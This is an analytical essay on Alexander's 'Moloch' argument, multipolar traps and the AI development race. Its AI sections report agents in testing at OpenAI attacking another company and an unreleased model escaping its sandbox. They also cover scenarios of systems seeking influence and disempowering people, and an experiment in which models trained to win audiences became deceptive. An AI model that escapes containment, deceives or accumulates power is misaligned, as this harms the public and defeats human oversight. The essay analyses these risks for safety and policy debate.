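# Moloch and Multipolar Traps: Competition, Coordination Failure and the AI Race

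## Alexander's argument that competition destroys values, and the replies to it

In a multipolar trap, several competitors each gain by sacrificing something they all value, so all end up worse off and none can safely stop alone. Arms races and overfishing are familiar examples. Social scientists have long studied such situations as collective action problems. The term "multipolar trap" comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. People who worry that AI companies are racing one another have borrowed much of their vocabulary from the essay.

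Alexander argues that competition, if it becomes intense enough, eliminates everything that does not help competitors win, including art, leisure, love and perhaps eventually consciousness. Readers have disputed whether this is true, whether AI developers are in such a trap, and whether the only way out is a single power that rules everyone. The general claim needs testing first, because if competition rarely destroys values, nobody needs a solution as drastic as a single ruling power.

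In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his 1955 poem "Howl". *Poetry and Theodicy* (Sevart, 2021) quotes the lines in which Ginsberg asks what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" ate up people's brains and imagination, and answers with Moloch and his "Ashcans and unobtainable dollars!" Alexander reads the poem as answering the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. His answer is that nobody does, and he personifies the system to emphasize that no person is running it.

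Alexander opens with an imaginary country that has two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Everybody hates the rules and no dictator benefits from them, but a citizen who expects the others to obey has a strong reason to obey too.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the fish farms

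Game theorists usually introduce such traps with the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Confessing saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five years if the other confesses. Two suspects who care only about their own sentences will therefore both confess, and each will serve five years instead of one.

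Alexander extends this to whole populations. People competing for some prize get a chance to win more of it by giving up some other value. He writes, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once all the survivors have made the trade, nobody is ahead any longer and the value is gone, and the process repeats when somebody finds something else to trade.

Alexander relies most on the example of a lake with 1,000 separately owned fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm without a filter costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's pollution and costs $300 a month. If *k* farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

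| Farms without a filter | Farm with a filter earns | Farm without a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who removes a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, a gain of $299 however many others are filtering. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. So each owner removes the filter, and everyone's profit falls from $700 to nothing.

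Agreement alone does not help much. Suppose *m* farms sign a pact to filter and the rest stay out. Each member earns *m* − 300 dollars and each outsider earns *m* dollars. A pact with fewer than 300 members leaves its members worse off than if no farm had filtered. A larger pact benefits its members, but outsiders still earn $300 more, so each member would prefer to leave while the others keep filtering.

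### Fourteen traps, several mechanisms

Alexander lists ten full traps and four partial ones. In the prisoner's dilemma and the fish farms, people fail to supply something that would benefit them all. Three others are escalating contests, in which everybody spends more to keep the same place. In a dollar auction, where losing bidders also pay, people can end up paying $10 for a one-dollar bill. Countries buy missiles because their neighbours do. Families take a second job to outbid others for houses near good schools, but the other families do the same, so they all end up with the same houses and less time at home.

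Two of the traps come from undercutting. A garment maker who would like to pay better wages would lose customers to a cheaper rival by doing so, and a local government that keeps its taxes and regulations loses businesses to one that cuts them.

The last three of the ten examples work by selection, so nobody has to choose anything. Rats on a crowded island split into sects, and the sects that give up art for scrounging lose fewer members in each generation, until no rat makes art. This would happen even if every rat were wise and kind. Farming peoples displaced foragers, although Alexander suspects that foragers lived better. Cancer cells outbreed the cells around them until the body dies.

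In the partial traps, some outside force such as social stigma keeps things from getting worse, and the damage is waste. Students pay for degrees because employers hire by degree. Scientists keep using weak statistical methods because striking results help their careers. American officials keep giving out corporate welfare, which Alexander put at around $100 billion a year, because they think donors expect it. Only 9% of Americans approved of Congress when he wrote, but representatives win elections on approval in their own districts, and 62% of Americans who knew who their representative was approved of that person.

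### What holds competition back

The world does not look like the rat island, and Alexander gives four reasons.

One is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it live in plenty until their numbers catch up with the food, and Alexander thinks humanity is now at that stage. He takes the idea from the economist Robin Hanson's *This is the Dream Time*. Hanson says wealth per person has risen only because income has grown faster than population. He argues that income growth must eventually slow, because even doubling once a century would multiply income by about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Nothing similar slows population growth so long as some groups, such as the Hutterites, keep having large families. Hanson concludes that people will return to near-subsistence incomes unless strong central controls prevent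 it. Unlike Alexander, he expects them to be basically happy at that level.

Physical limits are the next restraint. Starving workers produce little, so even a slaveholder who cares only for profit must feed people and let them sleep. Alexander goes further and argues, citing the historian John Moes, that the cruelty of slavery in the American South was bad business. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, disputes this in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, replying that the economic historian Robert Fogel found Southern slavery efficient and that this is the consensus. If Ricón is right about the history, this restraint was weaker than Alexander supposed, and Alexander's general fear looks better founded.

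Competition can also reward people for serving human values. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer working conditions that Ethiopians will accept. But this protection fails if the owner finds a pesticide that sickens customers without their knowing, or if five workers are competing for each job. It also doesn't cover values that neither customers nor workers hold, such as preserving a rare bird on the plantation's land.

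The last restraint is coordination through enforceable agreements, the only restraint that Alexander calls good. Governments, guilds, religions, schools and circles of friends all coordinate people this way. But the people inside these institutions compete for jobs and votes, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Stimulants and tracking devices push back the limits of the human body, and robots don't have those limits. A plantation that uses robots to pick coffee no longer needs to please its workers, and people without wages soon stop mattering as customers. Better propaganda makes winning votes depend less on governing well. The internet helps people organise, but it also supports untraceable markets that no authority could shut down. A superintelligence would by definition have more power than everybody trying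 to coordinate against it.

Alexander's most concrete example is population growth. Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have as many children as they can, calculated that if it began with 2% of the population and averaged eight children a couple while everyone else averaged two, it would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, but the plan fails because too many of the children leave the movement. According to the movement's own article, 80% of children from very religious families leave the church. If 80% leave Quiverfull, each couple's eight children include only 1.6 who stay, and the movement shrinks. A computer program that could copy itself would not need nine months to reproduce, and the copy would presumably start out with the original's values.

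Alexander does not say how fast any of this would happen, and the evidence so far is against him on excess resources. As Ricón points out, the burst of innovation in the Industrial Revolution took people out of the Malthusian trap, and fertility in rich countries has since dropped below two children per woman. Hanson would answer that averages do not matter if a few fast-growing groups persist. That claim concerns the very long run, or minds that can copy themselves, and Alexander's prediction depends on it too. He sees two likely endings: a superintelligence that maximises something worthless, or copied minds that compete until they have removed everything human from themselves. He hopes instead for a superintelligent "Gardener" that would protect human values, whereas the philosopher Nick Land would let the competition run.

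### How strict is real competition?

Economists reserve the term perfect competition for a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full information and no transport costs. Price then falls to the cost of production, and a firm that spends anything on another value goes under. Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argues that people who despair after reading Alexander are assuming that most of life works like this. They reason that any price that can buy strength must be paid, since otherwise a rival will pay it. Mowshowitz thinks that almost nothing works like this, and he goes through Alexander's list to show it. Poisons do not keep getting into the coffee. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike all the time. Most people caught in Malthusian traps still had lives outside work. (He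 gives up on Congress.)

Some of these replies are weak. That foragers "never fully died out" doesn't mean they fared well, and a military budget can be a modest share of the economy and still be a waste that every country would rather avoid. The larger problem is that Alexander agrees that the present is fairly pleasant, and he offers his four restraints to explain why. Mowshowitz is suspicious of that explanation. He says that someone who has consistently good luck is not relying on luck, and he would like people to study how human values keep winning instead of treating each win as a temporary escape. He also suggests that when people do give up everything to compete, it is usually because they want others to see them doing it, and seldom because it is more efficient, though he says openly that he has not yet justified this. The post opens his *Immoral Mazes* sequence, where he looks for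 such behaviour inside large corporate hierarchies.

Mowshowitz makes one exception to his optimism. He accepts that the ordinary defences would not hold against an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser.

Ricón thinks Alexander is wrong about people, and that it would be enough to relax the assumption that they are 100% selfish and "set it at just 95%". Hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards raised a similar doubt, asking whether Alexander had ignored the work of the anthropologist Joe Henrich and the economist Robert Frank on why people cooperate. Ricón adds that most real dilemmas repeat, so people can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and he cites an experiment by Khadjavi and Lange in which actual prisoners often cooperated.

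Suppose that, in the fish farm example, "95% selfish" means that an owner counts a dollar lost by others as five cents of his own. He then counts the harm to others from removing his filter as a $50 loss, against a gain of $299, so he removes it. He would keep it only if he counted other people's dollars at about 30 cents or more. A small amount of altruism therefore does not solve the problem directly.

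In theory, cooperation is easier to sustain when the owners face the same choice every month. If all of them filter until one stops, and then everyone stops for good, a cheat earns $999 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest owner earns $700 every month. Filtering is then the better choice for anyone who values next month's dollar at more than about 30 cents today. But the threat only works if owners can see who is cheating and are willing to wreck their own incomes to punish a single farm. With 1,000 farms, one broken filter might trigger the punishment.

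Ricón's own solution is a contract that binds nobody until all 1,000 owners have signed it, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. This removes the gain from staying outside, because an owner who refuses to sign prevents the contract from taking effect and earns nothing, like everyone else. One owner could still hold out for a payment of *P* dollars from each of the others, and would then earn 700 + 999*P* dollars while each of them earned 700 − *P*. As Ricón notes, the total stays at $700,000 and only the division changes.

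The contract does need a court, however, and Alexander himself describes coordination as "agreements plus enforcement". He and Ricón therefore disagree less about lakes than they seem to. Their disagreement is over how much enforcement people can create for themselves, and over what happens when the competitors are states, with no court above them. Ricón's evidence here is mixed. He cites studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, and one that did find some in labour protection. He was also reassured by shrinking nuclear stockpiles and falling American military spending, but he was writing at the end of 2015, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised European military budgets again.

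### One problem or many?

Ricón's most useful objection is that Alexander groups several different problems, a "Pantheon of Molochs", under one name. The dollar auction traps people who don't understand the game, and a single bystander can end it by explaining how it works. Las Vegas, where Alexander had the vision of waste he describes in the essay, exploits a quirk of human biology. Only some of the examples involve well-informed people following bad incentives.

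The example of the country of electric shocks supports him. Ricón imagines a family admitting over dinner that they all think the system is nonsense, and the admission spreading from group to group until the rules collapse. Learning what their neighbours think could be enough to end the shocks, because once everyone has stopped, nobody has a reason to start again. It could not be enough for the fish farmers on the lake. Even when all the farms are filtering, each owner still gains $299 by stopping, so the farmers need someone to fine those who do.

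His argument about cancer is less convincing. He says a cell would have no reason to turn cancerous if it understood that it would die with the body. But cells can't understand anything, and the ones that divide fastest still become more common.

Contributors to the Second Renaissance forum's entry *Multipolar Trap* describe the term as a new label for the collective action problem and say they cannot see why people such as Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risk, use it. They are largely right about the vocabulary. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent* argued that Alexander's concept would still add something if it usefully connected fields that had been separate.

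Alexander groups textbook collective action problems, which usually concern people who make choices, with cases involving rats and cells, which do not. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* objects that he never makes clear what Moloch is, and proposes evolutionary game theory as the better model. In that theory, a strategy spreads when it earns more than its rivals, whether or not anyone deliberately chose it. In Alexander's fish farming example, farms without filters always earn $300 more than farms with them. If the richer farms expand and the poorer ones close, filters will disappear from the lake even if no owner ever removes one.

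This also partly answers Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose *Meditations on Mot* uses Mot, the Canaanite god of death, to stand for everything people suffer for lack of technology. Ngo argues that we lack coordination for the same reason we lack flying cars, which is that it is hard to build, and no force is holding it back. He sees discord as the default, and institutions such as the limited liability company as inventions that took as much ingenuity as the steam engine. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but drop it as an explanation. That seems right for corporate welfare or incompatible hospital records. But where selection is at work, it adds a pressure against the value, because those who keep it lose ground in every round.

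Whether competition destroys a value completely depends on what winning requires. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this point early on, in *Moloch: optimisation, "and" vs "or"*. A political campaign might win on appearance alone, or it might need both some appearance and some substance to satisfy different groups of voters. In the second case, competition cannot drive substance to zero, however fierce it gets.

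### When less competition wins

Alexander later qualified his argument in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps, each of which depends on rare mutations. The parts are useless until all three are present, and each one makes the animal need 1% more food. Under strict competition, an animal with one part loses to its blind neighbours. If 1% more food means 1% fewer offspring, its descendants' share of the population falls by almost two-thirds in a hundred generations and by more than 99% in five hundred, probably long before the second part appears. Eyes evolve only where something has reduced the competition, such as a natural disaster that leaves empty land to recolonise. Alexander calls this slack, a term he credits to Mowshowitz. The eye would not spread without any competition either, so an intermediate level works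 best.

He finds the same pattern in human affairs. A researcher whose job is reviewed every year will write fashionable papers and never begin a ten-year project. Tenure gives researchers time for such projects. Japan's tariffs after the Second World War sheltered Toyota while it developed methods that American carmakers eventually had to copy.

No animal can take slack for itself, because one that relaxes gets outcompeted. Alexander's solution is competition on two levels, within groups and between them. Human cells rarely turn cancerous because bodies compete with other bodies, and those with good rules against cancer leave more descendants. Companies that reward work over office politics tend to beat companies that don't, and universities have a reason to find out whether tenure benefits them. Competition between groups can therefore protect cooperation inside them, which considerably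 amends the 2014 essay.

Hanson's view has moved in a related direction. In *Dreamtime Drift*, looking back on his original post almost fifteen years later, he worries that selection among cultures has become too weak to correct their mistakes, and that restoring it would be hard and painful.

Slack does not protect everything Alexander feared losing. The eye survives because it gives an advantage once complete. Nothing in the model protects a value that never gives one, and art on the rat island may be such a value. The two-level escape also needs many groups with their own rules, some of which fail while others spread. Foxes breed until they have eaten the rabbits and then starve, because no set of rules binds all foxes. Rules for humanity as a whole have no rival humanity to compete against, and there might be no chance to recover from a first mistake with them.

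## AI development as a multipolar trap

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI first. People who call this race a multipolar trap claim that the developers would slow down together if they could, but that each would lose too much by slowing down alone. If so, the trap is far more dangerous than the one in Alexander's lake example, because one developer's mistake could harm everybody and no court has authority over all the competitors.

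Much of the evidence that AI developers would like to slow down comes from the developers themselves. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter about slowing down, amid alarm over an attack on another company, Hugging Face, by AI agents being tested at OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His main reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

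Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs therefore want a government-backed scheme that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time. A lab that falls behind loses customers, and with them the money for the computers that train its next model. Its rivals' lead of a few months can also grow if each model helps to build its successor, which is Amodei's reason for slowing down. That possibility makes a joint pause more desirable, but it also increases the harm to a lab that pauses alone.

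Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, did much to bring Moloch into this debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Tegmark blamed competition and called the contest "a race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that April that Moloch was his name for the pressure on executives who might privately prefer to slow down. A reader of Madhav's summary of the conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted him as saying "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race".

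Those two phrases describe different situations. In a race to the bottom, each competitor gains by running. Nobody gains by winning a suicide race.

### Two games

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can each get ahead by skimping on safety, and found that adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. In one version, where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than skimping, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. The risk also usually rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

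The central dispute is over what a developer would do if it trusted its rival to hold back. Suppose there are two developers, A and B. In a prisoner's dilemma, A's payoffs might look like this, with higher numbers better, and B's are the mirror image:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns A one point more whatever B does. A has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that B will, so only an enforceable agreement that changes the payoffs will help.

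In a trust dilemma, the 3 and the 4 change places:

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

A now does best by copying B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of holding back is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. It is still a stable outcome for both sides to race, since neither wants to be the only one holding back. But it is also stable for both to hold back, and both prefer that outcome.

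In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, they argue, racing would be dangerous even for the state in the lead. A system that could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent would give that rival a reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. Such an advantage could come only from a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave the least time to learn how to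 control the system. If the developers did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country as well as its enemies.

This is a good argument that each state should prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. It is less clear that the states would then hold back, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Suppose America thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as extinction, it will build.

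Katzke and Futerman reply that states need only moderate confidence in each other, and less the better joint restraint is compared with joint racing. In the table above, raising the value of joint restraint from 4 to 10 lowers the threshold from 50% to 12.5%. But the threshold also depends on how bad it is to be the only one restraining. If that payoff is −10 instead of 1, and the other three keep their original values, A must be more than 92% sure that B will show restraint. The paper assumes states that dread being at a rival's mercy, and such states might well rate that outcome so low.

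So a lot depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, since it would need enormous data centres that other states could see. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2024. Amodei describes AI helping to build its successors across the industry, so this work happens inside companies that also serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed.

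The first table may often fit companies better, because a company that wins keeps the revenue while everyone bears the harm from a disaster. Which table fits also depends on what each company believes. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely will want to race even if its rivals stop, and a more worried competitor that knows this will expect to be left behind if it stops.

### Failures without a rogue AI

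The danger described so far comes from a single system that somebody built too hastily. Several researchers think competition could end badly even without such a system.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one such path in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As institutions hand more decisions to such systems, the measured goals gradually win out over the real ones, and people lose the ability to correct course. (The second half of his essay concerns systems that learn to seek influence for themselves, which is closer to the usual fear.)

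In 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, described a scenario called the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate fastest outcompete the rest. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until together they can run without people. Each company is pursuing production or profit as intended. By the time people agree that the companies are together using up land, water and air that humans need to live, they depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

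Christiano objected, in the discussion under Critch's post, that this could hardly happen if the AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what their owners wanted. He argued that owners do not want to die, and that an aligned system could warn them where things were heading and help them negotiate limits. In the meantime, it could compete just as hard and save the proceeds for them to use later. Critch replied that serving each owner well does not settle conflicts between owners, and that getting many parties to agree needs research of its own.

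The fish farm example suggests that both have a point. An honest adviser would correctly tell each owner that removing the filter gains $299. Good advice alone therefore wouldn't save the lake, but aligned advisers could save it by making a binding contract much cheaper to write and police. Their job would be easier in a trust dilemma, where the owners only need reassurance that the others will cooperate. Critch's story works only if these negotiations fail even when everyone's life depends on them. That seems hard to believe of a handful of well-advised companies, but much less so of hostile states.

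*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles, organisations that keep using people lose to those that don't. Institutions then need people less and have less reason to keep them content. For instance, a government that gets its revenue from automated firms can neglect its citizens in a way that a government dependent on their income tax cannot.

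Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Automated firms use their wealth to influence laws, the laws permit more automation, and a culture increasingly produced by AI makes it all seem normal. Eventually people no longer have the votes, wages or bargaining power they would need to change direction. Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. Alexander made a similar point in 2014 about coffee plantations that replace their workers with robots, but the 2025 paper adds that losses in one part of society remove the means of correcting losses in another.

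*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario, points out that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because a slow decline gives people time to object, and mass unemployment would arrive while the unemployed could still vote and riot. Governments have interrupted profitable industries for weaker reasons. One reply is that a country that interrupts its own AI industry falls behind one that doesn't, but this reply assumes that countries are in a multipolar trap. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore can't serve as independent evidence that they are.

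### An experiment with simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small piece of the argument directly. They had language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model, playing audience members with different backgrounds, read the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained the writing models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons. They then checked how often the messages contained falsehoods or other harmful content.

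| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Training the models to win was enough to make them lie, and Alexander says values disappear in this way.

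The rises are relative, so even the largest, 188.6%, would only take a model from one false post in a hundred to just under three. The simulated shoppers also never received the product, whereas real customers return things, leave reviews and sue, and real candidates have opponents and journalists who check their claims. The experiment can therefore show that competing for approval pushes a model towards deception when nothing counters it, but not how strong the effect would be in a real market. It does fit the definition of a trap in one respect. Vote shares always add up to 100%, so if both candidates trained their models this way, their gains would cancel out and the extra disinformation would remain.

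### What the companies did in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. In a remark repeated by Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

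This argument is stronger than the fish farmers' reasoning. A lone farmer who keeps a filter loses money but leaves the lake slightly cleaner. Anthropic was saying that its restraint could make the world less safe as well as lose it business. That may be true if the rivals are more reckless and a safety-minded leader can influence them. But a company that simply wanted to carry on would say the same thing, and outsiders have little means of telling whether that is Anthropic's motive.

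OpenAI did slow down alone for a while. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that it had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI later referred to a pause in September, "at a real competitive cost". But according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, by 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, which was so popular that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A leading lab can evidently stop some of its work for a time and survive. Stopping for a year would be harder, and Altman was already talking to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

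Amodei's plan includes steps a company can take alone and steps it can't. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Agreed limits on the rate of progress would need the whole industry, and he warned that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He would join a coordinated slowdown but not a complete pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first.

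He also thinks competition can promote safety. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it resembles Alexander's point that competition sometimes rewards people for serving human values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad trade if Anthropic's safety standards are too low, as he believes they are.

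On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a restraint on competition, which it otherwise praises for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The proposed measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

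Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called this measure an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would need to mitigate. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within such a limit and still make its models more capable in the second stage.

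Two rivals had now shown each other figures they would normally keep secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledging that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. In a trust dilemma, such disclosure is progress, because the labs can't trust limits they can't check. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it is usually dangerous, because a lab that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Which effect is larger will probably depend on whether an agreement follows soon.

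### Is talk of a trap an excuse?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people who feared AI were dismissing the idea of slowing it down without having examined it. She argued that if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, racing to build it is not in even a selfish developer's interest, and that calling it an arms race hides this. She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Most of these never offered their developers the prospect of money or military strength that AI does. Nuclear power did offer the prospect of large profits, though, so profit alone does not make a technology unstoppable.

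In a trust dilemma, people can make the race inevitable if enough of them say that it is. With the payoffs in the table above, a developer will restrain if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain, but will race if it thinks the chance is 40%. Fatalism makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer races whatever it expects others to do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation shapes those incentives. He also notes that the company asking for a slower race is currently winning it, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. So far, the industry mostly does police itself. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino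 (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A multipolar trap can explain why a company won't slow down alone, but it doesn't easily explain why the company would oppose a rule that slows its competitors too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, criticized OpenAI along these lines, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. But if competitive pressure is what prevents caution, safeguards that bind only OpenAI don't relieve that pressure.

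## One benevolent superintelligence or unrestrained competition

A safeguard that binds only one company leaves its rivals free to ignore it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander makes the same point about whole societies. He imagines one that isolates itself, keeps its markets under human control and bans research on strong AI, while the rest of the world does not. It will eventually face foreign armies, cheaper foreign goods or a catastrophe that began abroad. It can then lose, join the race, or spend more and more of its wealth on staying isolated. Alexander was answering reactionary bloggers who wanted an authoritarian state to provide this isolation, but his argument also applies to a well-run democracy.

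He concludes that only a power with no competitors could protect human values permanently, and he calls this power the Gardener. He personifies these values, which include art, science, love and other fragile things, as Elua, a god from Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novels.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an arrangement a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule. A singleton could be an AI, a dictator, a democratic world government, or even a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Alexander has an AI in mind because of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine that can design a smarter machine starts a cycle, and if the cycle is fast enough, the first system to enter it could get far enough ahead to suppress every rival for good. Alexander thought humanity would be doomed if several competitors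 reached that stage at the same time.

That step looks less secure than it did in 2014. The leading AI companies are months apart, and automated research has not yet put any of them far ahead. If they stay close, a Gardener will not emerge just because one system was first, and somebody would have to create it by agreement or by force.

### Wanting to rule the universe

Alexander admits that perfect coordination from above risks producing a Stalin, and that freedom from all central authority leaves people caught in every multipolar trap. He calls this "a really hard problem". But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, that Alexander sides with coordination from above by the end of the essay, where he calls installing a Gardener "the only way".

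Carlsmith replies that the argument depends on facts nobody has established, including how uncompetitive goodness is, even in the long run, and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear of misaligned AI, expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps.

How much of a competitive disadvantage good values create depends partly on whether acting on them can wait. Christiano's aligned AI gives up almost nothing, because it competes now and uses what it gains to pursue its values later. Somebody who wants a galaxy full of art can do the same and start on the art in a million years. But somebody who wants to avoid cruelty to people alive today can't postpone that, and they will fall behind if cruelty gives their competitors an advantage. Alexander's prediction is therefore more plausible for values that can't be postponed.

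Carlsmith is also uneasy about the wish itself. In Yudkowsky's picture, nearly any capable agent will want power over everything, because power helps with almost any goal. People who hold this view can't easily condemn a misaligned AI for being grabby, since they hope that a grabby system with better values will win. Carlsmith thinks important lessons are hard to see in a theory that contains only agents, goals and resources. People developed checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism after long experience of rulers who were sure they meant well.

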